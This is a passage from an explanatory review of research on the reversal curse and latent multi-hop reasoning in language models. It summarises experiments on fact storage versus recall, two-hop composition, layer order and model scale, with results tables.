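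The researchers consider the objection that a model might just pick the name that appeared alongside the description in training. They reply that this should have worked for both groups of facts, but it worked for only one. The same reply counts against the idea that training on a fact in one order creates a link in both directions, because the models should have been able to use such a link for the description-first facts too.

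Multiple-choice prompts show the names, and being able to start from them also explains why the results differ so much from those of the log-probability tests. Berglund and colleagues compared the right name with a wrong one too, but their prompts contained only the description. Lampinen and colleagues did not show the options either. In both tests the model had to get from the description to the name, and neither group found that it could.

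### Learning facts and learning to answer

There is clearer evidence that a model can store a fact but fail to produce it, though it comes from forward questions. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated learning facts from learning "request forms", the paper's term for different ways of asking for the same fact. The experiments mainly used Pythia-410M, a small open model.

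Two copies of the model were first trained on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy's training data contained only statements, such as "The capital of A is B". The other's contained the same facts in five forms, including questions, commands and dialogue. Both copies were then trained on 1,000 new capitals, given only as statements.

Both copies correctly completed "The capital of X is" for more than 99 percent of the new countries tested. The researchers then tried "- Capital of X:", a list format that neither copy had trained on. The copy that had seen only statements scored 0.0 percent, and the other scored 97.7 percent. Because both copies had identical training on the new facts, the difference must come from what they had learned before. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts did not help.

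Earlier practice with currencies, or even with capitals assigned to the wrong countries, also helped. On two unfamiliar request forms, average accuracy was 94 percent after practice with currencies and 68 percent after practice with the wrong capitals, compared with 1 percent after practice with statements alone. The benefit was smaller for "X's capital is", which had less in common with the practised forms. There, the five-form copy scored 17 percent and the other copy 4 percent.

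Jang and colleagues traced much of the effect to what they call the context state, the network's internal activity at the last token before the answer. They ran the statement-only copy on "The capital of X is", recorded this state, and inserted it as the same copy processed "- Capital of X:". Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on the statement form from 99.7 to 2.3 percent.

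Inserting a state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1 percent. That state could not have supplied the right capital, so the answer must have come from what the model had already stored about X. This is good evidence that the fact was in the weights and that the model failed to retrieve it because of the list format.

The context state also mattered during learning. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on the same sentences while pushing its context state towards the one produced by other request forms, then tested it without the push. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent after normal training and 10.0 percent after training with random pushes.

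All these request forms name the country and ask for the capital, so the experiment shows that a forward link can exist and be blocked, but not that training on a forward fact also creates a reverse link. A similar swap could test for a reverse link. Suppose a model has trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob". If inserting a state from a prompt about another couple makes the model complete "Bob's wife is" with "Alice", the link from Bob to Alice must already be in the weights.

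Jang and colleagues add that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms, and that the effect depends on what a model has already learned about a request form. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model, answered 60 percent of the list-format questions without any intervention.

### Encoded facts and recalled facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google and the Technion (2026) made the same distinction for large commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each. In one of these facts, the source is the band Oasis and the target is the Boardwalk club, where they played their first gig.

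To test whether a model has "encoded" a fact, the researchers give it the page up to just before the target and ask it to complete the sentence. In a second version, they replace the unfinished sentence with a direct question. The model answers each version eight times without reasoning first. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right in at least one version.

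A model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes the same threshold on all four questions asked without the page, two forward and two reverse. The test is strict because knowledge should not depend on a question's wording or direction. The standard for encoding is deliberately lower, since one success in a familiar setting is enough to show that a model has stored something.

By these measures, GPT-5 had encoded about 95 percent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro about 98 percent. When the models had to answer immediately, GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall about 34 percent of the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro about 26 percent. The gap between encoding and recall was larger for rare facts. GPT-5 had encoded 91 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and could directly recall 53 percent of those it had encoded. For the most visited pages, it had encoded 98 percent and could directly recall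 78 percent of those.

Reverse questions were harder too, and letting the models reason before answering (which the researchers call "thinking") removed most of the difference in the two newer models. These are the shares of encoded facts that each model recalled:

| Model | Forward, immediate (%) | Reverse, immediate (%) | Forward, with reasoning (%) | Reverse, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
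| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 95.0 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 81.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 92.8 | 85.6 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were trained specifically to reason, whereas the researchers had to prompt GPT-4.1 to write out its steps. In the models trained this way, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly.

When the models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder for them than forward ones. GPT-5 answered 90.7 percent of the reverse questions correctly and 86.0 percent of the forward ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that models store the association in both directions. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a later summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) write that "the reversal curse is a recall problem."

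The study gives good evidence that models store many facts they fail to produce, but its evidence on reversal is weaker. In the encoding test, the model is always given the source and asked for the target, so a fact can count as encoded when only the forward link exists. In the multiple-choice test, the model sees four possible sources, and forward links from them would be enough to identify the right one.

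The facts also come from the real world, so GPT-5 may have seen them in both orders during training. Wikipedia may mention Oasis before the Boardwalk, for example, while an article about Manchester's music venues mentions the Boardwalk first. GPT-5's 74 percent on reverse questions is therefore not evidence that it reversed facts it had seen in only one order. It may also have failed some of those questions despite having learned the reverse link.

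The answer may differ between real and invented facts. For many well-known facts, the model probably has a reverse link, but one that is weaker or harder to activate. For facts that researchers invented and stated in only one order, the log-probability tests showed no sign of a reverse link, and the simplest explanation is that the model never formed one.

### Searching for the answer in writing

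A model that reasons before it answers can get from target to source without a reverse link. For example, if asked which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model might write that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, list some bands from the city, and recall where each of them first played. When it reaches Oasis, it recalls the Boardwalk through the forward link from the band to its first venue, and stops.

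Suppose that c is the probability that the right candidate comes up in the search, and f is the probability that the model then recalls the forward fact and sees that it fits. If the model never settles on a wrong candidate first, its chance of answering the reverse question is

P(correct) = c × f

If c is 0.8 and f is 0.9, the model would get 72 percent of reverse questions right without any reverse links. In a multiple-choice question, c is 1 because the right name is always on the list. Similarly, GPT-4 might have found more of the children in the celebrity test if it had gone through famous actors and recalled each one's mother.

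Reasoning models write down candidate answers and revise them. A lab at Columbia University shows sample answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, before and after further training with reinforcement learning. One question is which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant. The original model places the dam in South Africa and gives that as its answer. The retrained model suggests Mexico, considers Yucatán, then recalls that the dam is on the Grijalva River in Chiapas, and answers Mexico. This is a forward question, but proposing and checking candidates would also work for a reverse one.

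Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have stored, rather than derive them from other facts. One reason they give is that reasoning recovered only 5 to 20 percent of the facts a model had not encoded, a far smaller share than for encoded facts. But searching through candidate answers would produce the same pattern, because the search works only if the model has stored the forward fact. They also argue that each question concerns a single fact, so a model that has stored the answer has no need to derive it. This is true of forward questions, but for reverse questions it assumes that the model has stored the fact in a form it can use to answer in that direction.

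Reasoning could also help by letting a model recall details about the Boardwalk until its own text resembles a passage that named the club before the band. If the model then completed that passage from memory, it would be using a real reverse link that the question alone had failed to activate. A correct final answer does not show how reasoning helped.

If a model answers reverse questions by searching through candidates, it should fail more often when there are many plausible candidates and little to narrow them down, as with an unknown person's name. If it has stored a reverse link, the right answer should be more probable even when the model sees no options and writes no reasoning steps. GPT-3 showed no such increase for invented facts. Even models that had learned to answer in both directions appeared to store each direction separately, so a correct reverse answer, with or without written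 reasoning, is not evidence that the model stores a single fact it can use in both directions.

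## Can models combine two facts they learned separately?

Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is then a two-hop question. The first hop goes from Russ to Hay, and the second from Hay to Showing. The model has to identify Hay, the bridge entity, even though the question doesn't contain the name.

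Both hops follow the order of the training text, so the reversal curse does not apply. The difficulty is giving the city immediately through latent reasoning, without first writing "Hay".

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues tested this in 2022 by asking GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. As *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) recounts, the models consistently failed to combine facts that they could state separately. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap:

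gap = (questions where the model knows both facts but gives the wrong combined answer) ÷ (questions where it knows both facts)

A small test in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) illustrates the formula. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, correctly answered both single questions for each of 20 two-hop chains but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, so the gap was 8 ÷ 20, or 40 percent. With another wording of the combined questions, it got 14 right, and the gap was 30 percent. The models in this test often stopped halfway and gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

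### How a two-hop test can mislead

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. A model might just associate Ono with the song, so the researchers also gave each model the incomplete prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if either produced "Yoko Ono". This removes lucky guesses, but not answers that the model memorized from a web page stating the combined fact.

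Testing a model on invented facts rules out memorized answers, but it can underestimate the model's ability to combine facts. A model sees a real fact in many contexts during pretraining, whereas it learns an invented one from a short round of fine-tuning on similar sentences. If it can't combine invented facts, the artificial training may be to blame. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, warn against both overestimating and underestimating this ability. Their paper first appeared as *The Two-Hop Curse*, a name other researchers still use for the failure, but they gave it a more cautious title when they revised it in 2025.

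### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets of three names, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. For 450 sets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once directly, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 sets, the data contained only the single facts. Each item appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 question-answer pairs.

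The researchers fine-tuned four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, and asked them two-hop questions about the 243 sets. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

For the two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers could also measure the loss on the correct city. Throughout training, it was almost the same as the loss on cities shuffled at random among the questions. As in the log-probability test of the reversal curse, the models rated the right answer about as likely as a random one.

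### Does the model run out of layers?

One possible explanation is that a transformer processes information layer by layer, from bottom to top. The model can use Hay's birthplace only if it is stored above the layers that identify Hay as Russ's spouse. If the birthplace is stored lower down, processing has already passed those lower layers by the time the model identifies Hay, the bridge entity.

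Biran and colleagues found signs of this problem in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the network's internal activity at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into a prompt that makes the model describe whatever entity the activity represents. This produced the bridge entity in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly from early layers, while the final answer formed in later ones. When a model answered correctly about each fact separately but failed to combine them, the bridge entity generally appeared later than in successful cases. The researchers copied activity from a later layer back into an earlier one so that the model processed it again. This corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, but they counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so these figures show what is possible when the best pair is chosen for each failure in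 hindsight.

Balesni and colleagues tested the layer-order explanation by controlling which layers of Llama 3 8B learned each set of invented facts. To put the facts in the right order, they trained only the lower layers, up to layer 12, on facts about spouses, and only layers 12 to 24 on facts about birthplaces. They then trained the whole network on two-hop questions and repeated the cycle. The accuracy of direct answers stayed close to chance. The researchers also point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so layer order alone would predict an accuracy of around 50 percent rather than zero.

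Next, they tried to make the model find the bridge entity by adding a second loss while it trained on two-hop questions. This loss rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse". One version trained the activity at that point to predict the word "Hay", and the other trained it to resemble the network's input vector for that word. Neither version improved direct answers. The added loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance level on new ones, so the model had only memorized the bridge entity for each training question. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model did represent the right bridge entity in a new question.

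### Where the models succeeded

The same models could combine invented facts under easier conditions. Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions directly, without fine-tuning, when its prompt contained facts about 11 sets of names in random order. It also answered some after fine-tuning on documents that stated both facts about a set together.

Success when both facts appear in the same document is weak evidence of reasoning. If Russ and Showing appear in the same text, training makes "Showing" more probable after "Russ", so the model can answer without using the link through Hay. Accuracy dropped when the researchers put facts about other people between the two relevant ones. With ten sets of these facts in between, accuracy was no better than chance, although the loss was still lower on the right answer than on a random one.

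The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small sets of facts that linked invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked about the real things without naming them, for example who created Nadia's favourite language (Martin Odersky). No document could have contained the combined fact, so the model had no answer to memorize.

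The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and answered roughly 20 percent of the two-hop questions directly. A model that always combined the facts it knew would have scored about 65 percent. The result was still well above chance, which shows that a language model can combine two facts from separate documents without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers were surprised that the results differed from those with fully invented facts, and they could not explain the difference.

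### An output that has to serve as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from how a model learns the bridge entity. "Russ's spouse is Hay" trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. To answer the two-hop question directly, the model must use its internal output from the first fact as the input for the second, and the two representations may not match. Wang and Sun make a similar claim about reversal in their binding hypothesis. Writing out the steps avoids the mismatch because the model reads the word "Hay" after writing it.

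The idea was speculative when they proposed it, but Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, has since found direct evidence for it. Shi fine-tuned models on changes to real facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship, and then asked about the new country without naming it, such as who its head of state is. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30 percent of 213 such questions correctly, compared with 54 percent for the same kinds of question about the original facts before the changes. In many of the wrong answers, the model named the new country instead of its head of state.

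Shi then looked at the network's activity at the end of phrases such as "the country she is a citizen of". If the new country was Japan, this activity should resemble the activity when the model processes the word "Japan". After fine-tuning, it was closer to the activity for the new country than for the old one in only 38 percent of questions, up from 23 percent before. Replacing it with the activity for the new country's name in a neutral sentence raised accuracy on a sentence-completion version of the questions from between 21 and 28 percent, depending on the training method, to about 55 percent. The second hop therefore worked more often when the bridge entity was in a form the model could use.

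Shi also added a loss that trained the model to represent the new country in this form, which raised accuracy from 30 to 71 percent. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the loss uses descriptions much like those in the two-hop questions. The two losses that Balesni and colleagues had tried scored 29 and 26 percent in the same test. Shi attributes their lower scores to training the model towards the word as an output or as a raw input, rather than towards the model's state after reading the word. But all of Shi's bridge entities were already familiar to the model, whereas a newly invented name like Hay has no well-established representation to train towards.

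### One hundred thousand biographies

Fine-tuning might still be part of the problem, so Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people, modelled on Allen-Zhu and Li's, and gave each person one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy.

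The pretraining text gave single facts about everyone. In most versions of the experiment, it also gave combined facts about one group, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of this exposed group, and then tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. These are some of the results for a model the size of GPT-2 small:

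| Combined facts in pretraining | Exposed group, two-hop (%) | Held-out group, single facts (%) | Held-out group, two-hop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Both kinds, also as structured data | 76 | 82 | 1 |

None of the nine mixtures of added text helped the held-out group. Even when a model answered both single questions about a held-out person correctly, it never answered the two-hop question correctly.

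The 76 percent for the exposed group is probably not evidence of reasoning, because the pretraining text already stated combined facts about these people. A model could recall that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford without working out who the friend is. This would explain why sentences that name the friend did not help when used alone. Those sentences train the model to predict "Ashford" after the friend's name, but the question doesn't include that name. A general ability to chain facts should also have improved scores on three-hop questions, where the models got about 1 percent.

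With the mixture that produced the 76 percent overall score, the model answered only 60 percent of two-hop questions correctly when it knew both single facts. If it were combining the facts, knowing both should have raised its score. Karmim and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they also conclude that the added text taught the model associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

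The largest model tested had only 774 million parameters, and the researchers tested the added text only on the smallest model. They argue that scale would not change the result, because the compositionality gap persisted in earlier models with up to 175 billion parameters and making a model larger does not supply the missing training text. However, recent frontier models have improved on two-hop questions, so this argument is less secure than the experimental results.

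### Do the two studies conflict?

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can answer two-hop questions directly only about people who appeared in combined contexts during pretraining. An apparent counterexample is that Llama could sometimes answer two-hop questions about people like Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who did not appear in Llama's pretraining data.

The studies agree if the requirement applies to the bridge entity rather than to the person in the question. Nadia is new to the model, but pretraining text probably uses Scala in many combinations. For example, an article might mention the creator of the language a piece of software is written in without naming the language. Hay and the friends in the held-out biographies never appeared in such combinations. People in the held-out group had friends only within that group, so Karmim and colleagues could not tell whether the person in the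 question or the bridge entity needed the exposure.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, had already separated the two in a simpler setting. They trained small transformers on facts made of symbols and used only some of those facts in two-hop training questions. After long training, the models could answer new two-hop questions even if the first fact had never appeared in a two-hop training question, but they consistently failed if the second fact had never appeared in one.

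In a further test, the researchers trained the model on questions that used certain facts as the first hop but never as the second. The model still could not use those facts as the second hop. It therefore needs practice using each fact as a second hop, even when the bridge entity is already familiar.

Put together, the experiments fit this pattern:

| Experiment | First fact seen in combinations? | Second fact seen in combinations? | Direct answers |
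|---|---|---|---|
| Invented spouses and birthplaces | No | No | Chance |
| Held-out biographies | No | No | About 1% |
| Invented people, real bridge entities | No | Probably | About 20% |
| Symbols, new first fact | No | Yes | Improve late in training |
| Symbols, new second fact | Yes | No | Fail |

Ye and colleagues call the success with new first facts illusory. In their data, a two-hop question begins with the same symbols as a question about the first fact alone. The model processes each symbol using only the earlier ones, so its internal activity is identical up to that point, and training on single facts also trains the first hop. The second hop has no such overlap. This explains why the first hop is easier, but the model still gives right answers about facts that were never combined in training. The success also appeared only when 80 percent of the facts were available for two-hop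 training questions, not when the share was 50 or 30 percent.

Nobody knows how often Llama's pretraining text used each real fact as a second hop, so the explanation for the 20 percent is a guess. One could test it by pretraining a model on many combinations involving an invented language, then fine-tuning the model on two new facts about that language: whose favourite it is and who designed it. If the explanation is right, the model should be able to use the fact about the favourite in two-hop questions, but not the fact about the designer.

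### Learning the same fact twice

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, offer a reason why the second fact needs its own practice. They trained an eight-layer transformer on about 40,000 random facts and several times as many two-hop examples. By the time it had fitted its training data, it answered at most 9 percent of new two-hop questions correctly. With around 50 times as much training, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement known as grokking. But accuracy stayed at zero on questions that used the 5 percent of facts never included in two-hop examples, even after 2 million training steps. The lower layers found the bridge entity, and the upper layers held a second copy of the facts needed for the second hop. Training did not push the model to copy a fact there unless the fact had served as a second hop. When comparing two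 entities, the model could look up both facts side by side in the lower layers, and it succeeded with facts that it had never seen in a comparison.

This also explains the failure with Russ and Hay. The training data for the 243 test sets contained only single facts, like the 5 percent of facts that Wang and colleagues' model could not combine. More two-hop examples about other couples would probably not have helped.

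Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by estimating how much information a model stores. If there are N people with R relations each, naming one person takes log₂ N bits, and a model could store the answers in three ways:

- memorize every two-hop answer: N × R² × log₂ N bits
- store each single fact once and look facts up twice: N × R × log₂ N bits
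- store each single fact twice, in lower and upper layers: 2 × N × R × log₂ N bits

With 1,000 people and 17 relations, these come to about 2.9 million, 170,000 and 340,000 bits. Earlier work had found that transformers can store roughly 2 bits of facts per parameter, so the size of model needed for a task indicates how much the model has to store. The results fitted two copies best when the models answered directly, and were closer to one copy when they wrote out the bridge entity. Johnston and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, partly because they tested a limited range of model and dataset sizes and the argument depends on the 2-bit figure being right.

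Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the training data needed for direct answers grows exponentially with the number of hops in the chain, while the number of layers needed grows linearly.

If models fail to combine facts because their upper layers lack facts stored in lower ones, running the same layers twice should help. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a looped transformer that feeds its output through the same weights again. This model could combine two facts even when the second had never appeared in a two-hop example, which their ordinary transformer could not do.

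This success may not carry over to normal language model training. In Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), looped models that passed the bridge entity to the second loop as if it were an input word answered almost all new two-hop questions when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models usually are, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both facts.

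## Do larger and newer models do better?

Newer models are much better than older ones at combining two well-known facts without writing out the steps. Larger models also seem to learn more from training text that is related to a question by theme and not only by wording. There is no comparable evidence of progress on reversal. In controlled tests, larger autoregressive models have been no better than smaller ones at reversing facts they saw in only one order, though few of these tests have used large recent models.

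### Reversal across model sizes

The largest GPT-3 model that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned on invented celebrities had 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. If size helped with reversal, the log-probability of the right name should rise above that of a random name as the models get larger. These are the gaps between the two, averaged over the three runs at each size:

| Parameters | Average gap (right name minus random name) | Range over three runs |
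|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −0.52 | −0.97 to −0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.57 | −0.99 to −0.28 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.77 | −0.94 to −0.56 |
| 175 billion | −0.20 | −0.70 to 0.28 |

The gap is closest to zero in the largest model, but that model's three runs differ from each other by more than the four models' averages do. These results give no reason to expect that a model ten times larger would start to prefer the right name.

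The comparison between sizes is weakened because the researchers searched for the best training settings only on the smallest GPT-3 and then used them for all four sizes. Other settings might have suited the larger models better, although the largest one learned the facts well in the forward direction.

### Reversal in newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the celebrity test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still illustrates the reversal curse with GPT-4's 2023 answers about Tom Cruise and his mother. That pair would now make a poor test because so many papers and articles have discussed it that newer models have probably trained on the reversed fact. The more obscure pairs on the original list would be less affected.

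The nearest substitute is Calderon and colleagues' test of facts from Wikipedia. When the models had to answer immediately, all but one of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recalled fewer facts in reverse than forwards. The gap was about 6 to 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, far smaller than GPT-4's in the celebrity test, but the two tests are too different to show a trend. Calderon and colleagues used only facts with a single correct answer in each direction, whereas many of the celebrities' parents are obscure people with common names.

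Their results for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, show the effect of size more clearly. The share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. The share it had stored but could not recall grew, peaking at 40 percent without reasoning and 33 percent with it. Some of this growth is expected, because a model that stores more facts has more facts it can fail to recall. Still, the larger models gained much more in storage than in recall.

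Controlled tests on newer models have mostly used small ones, such as Qwen3.5-4B in Jeon and colleagues' comparison and Llama 3.2 1B in Ma and colleagues' experiment. After training on facts in one direction, both models answered few or none of the reverse questions. They are years newer than GPT-3 but much smaller than its largest version, so these results show that newer training methods have not removed the problem in small models, but they provide little evidence about large ones.

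*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes experiments to distinguish two possible causes of reversal failures: the order of the training text, and a failure to understand that one relation is the inverse of another. The researchers attribute these failures to order. Models trained on facts in both orders answered forward and reverse questions almost equally well. A model's score on reverse questions can therefore improve greatly because of its training data alone.

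Models that reason before answering need a more careful test. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) adapts Berglund and colleagues' set of celebrities. While the models learn facts that put the name first, they also practise producing names from the set at random, an exercise the original experiment did not include. The researchers also keep the 30 test names out of every earlier example in which the model has to name the person who fits a description.

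The researchers argue that a model can then find the answer only by directly reversing the fact. But a reasoning model could also search by writing out the names, and practice at producing them might make this easier. A good score would therefore not show that the model had learned a link from the description to the name.

### First and second hops in Llama 2

Early research on two-hop questions suggested that size helps with only one of the two hops. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, examined how three sizes of Llama 2 processed 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity, which links the two hops, is Stevie Wonder in this example.

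To measure the first hop, the researchers took a layer's activity at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. They then checked whether the start of Stevie Wonder's name was more probable than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". In a second version, the comparison phrase kept the song but changed the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

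To measure the second hop, they shifted the activity slightly in the direction that made Stevie Wonder's name more probable. If the model was using the bridge entity, its predictions for the full prompt should have moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts that changed in the expected direction, which would be 50 percent by chance:

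| Parameters | First hop, song changed (%) | First hop, relation changed (%) | Second hop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| 13 billion | 72 | 64 | 65 |
| 70 billion | 78 | 76 | 61 |

The first hop improved with model size, but the second did not. Each figure comes from the highest-scoring layer, so the figures are somewhat inflated, but this applies to all three models. The second-hop figure also counts any shift in the right direction, however small, so it doesn't measure how often the model answered correctly.

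Yang and colleagues suggest that the lack of progress on the second hop may explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger GPT-3 models. Those models answered more single questions correctly, but their ability to answer combined questions improved more slowly.

Success rates were much higher than average for some kinds of question. At every model size, when a prompt asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the first hop succeeded at least 92 percent of the time with the anthem changed, and the second hop succeeded at least 82 percent of the time.

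### Countries and years

The follow-up *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) measured correct answers instead. The researchers wanted to exclude questions that a model could answer from a direct association. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" just because her name often appears near those words in its training data.

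The researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training sets and removed every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. For each model, they then excluded any question it could answer without the starting entity, and counted only cases where it knew both single facts.

GPT-4o got 7.6 percent of these questions right when it answered directly and 92.8 percent when it wrote out the steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best direct score, at 8.4 percent. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini on the questions where both models had learned the facts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

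These averages mostly reflect questions whose bridge entity is a year, such as "The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born". They make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, or 96 percent, and GPT-4o answered 5.7 percent of them directly. It directly answered 84.5 percent of the questions whose bridge entity was a country, but the full set had only 166 of those.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models learn facts about countries in combination more often during pretraining than facts about years. This fits the results on invented facts, where a model could use a fact as the second hop only if its training had included examples of that use. Text often mentions a person's or a university's country without naming it, but seldom refers to a year as the year someone was born.

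The follow-up also has limited but clean evidence that models can learn to combine facts during pretraining. The researchers could check every training sequence in order for OLMo 7B, an open model. They found 110 questions, each combining two facts, for which the model knew both single facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, and for 12 of these it had learned the single facts first. No training sequence had contained both the starting entity and the answer.

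### Recent models on chained questions

Models released in 2025 are far better at this kind of question. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) builds on Greenblatt's tests of how well commercial models answer multi-hop questions without written reasoning. Greenblatt's main test, from January 2026, starts with a question whose answer is a number and uses that number in the next question, for example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

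The dataset makes guessing difficult. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score less than 5 percent, and the same is true of the intermediate numbers. The facts in a question are largely unrelated, so a web page is unlikely to state the combined fact. Greenblatt also left out steps that a model might treat as a fixed phrase. For example, "the 17th US president" is so closely tied to Andrew Johnson that asking when that president was born would be almost a single-fact question.

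Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single questions correctly, and 96.8 percent of the combined questions when it could reason first. The facts themselves were therefore easy for a strong model. The scores for immediate answers were much lower:

| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Progress was uneven, as Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show what the strongest current models can do.

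Most of the questions in Yang and colleagues' follow-up also had a number as the bridge entity, and the best models of 2024 answered only about 6 percent of those. The two datasets differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But GPT-4's low score on Greenblatt's test suggests that the test wasn't much easier, and that the rise to 60 percent reflects a real improvement.

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved their scores with the help of filler tokens, which are tokens irrelevant to the question. In this case, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and 18 percent on three-hop questions, while Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 percent. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler.

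Gemini 3 Pro needed a workaround because users cannot turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the model's reply, put 20 worked examples in the prompt and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned undetected if the service relaying its replies had left the reasoning out. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that this had greatly inflated the scores. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made no substantial difference. Gemini also did badly on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have helped it answer.

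In another experiment, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each step, listing all the possible answers, such as every Nobel laureate in physics by year. With the tables and the question repeated in its prompt, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones, again without written reasoning. Since it could usually follow the chain when it could read the facts, much of its trouble with the original questions must come from having to recall each fact from its weights partway through.

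### A forecast from 2023

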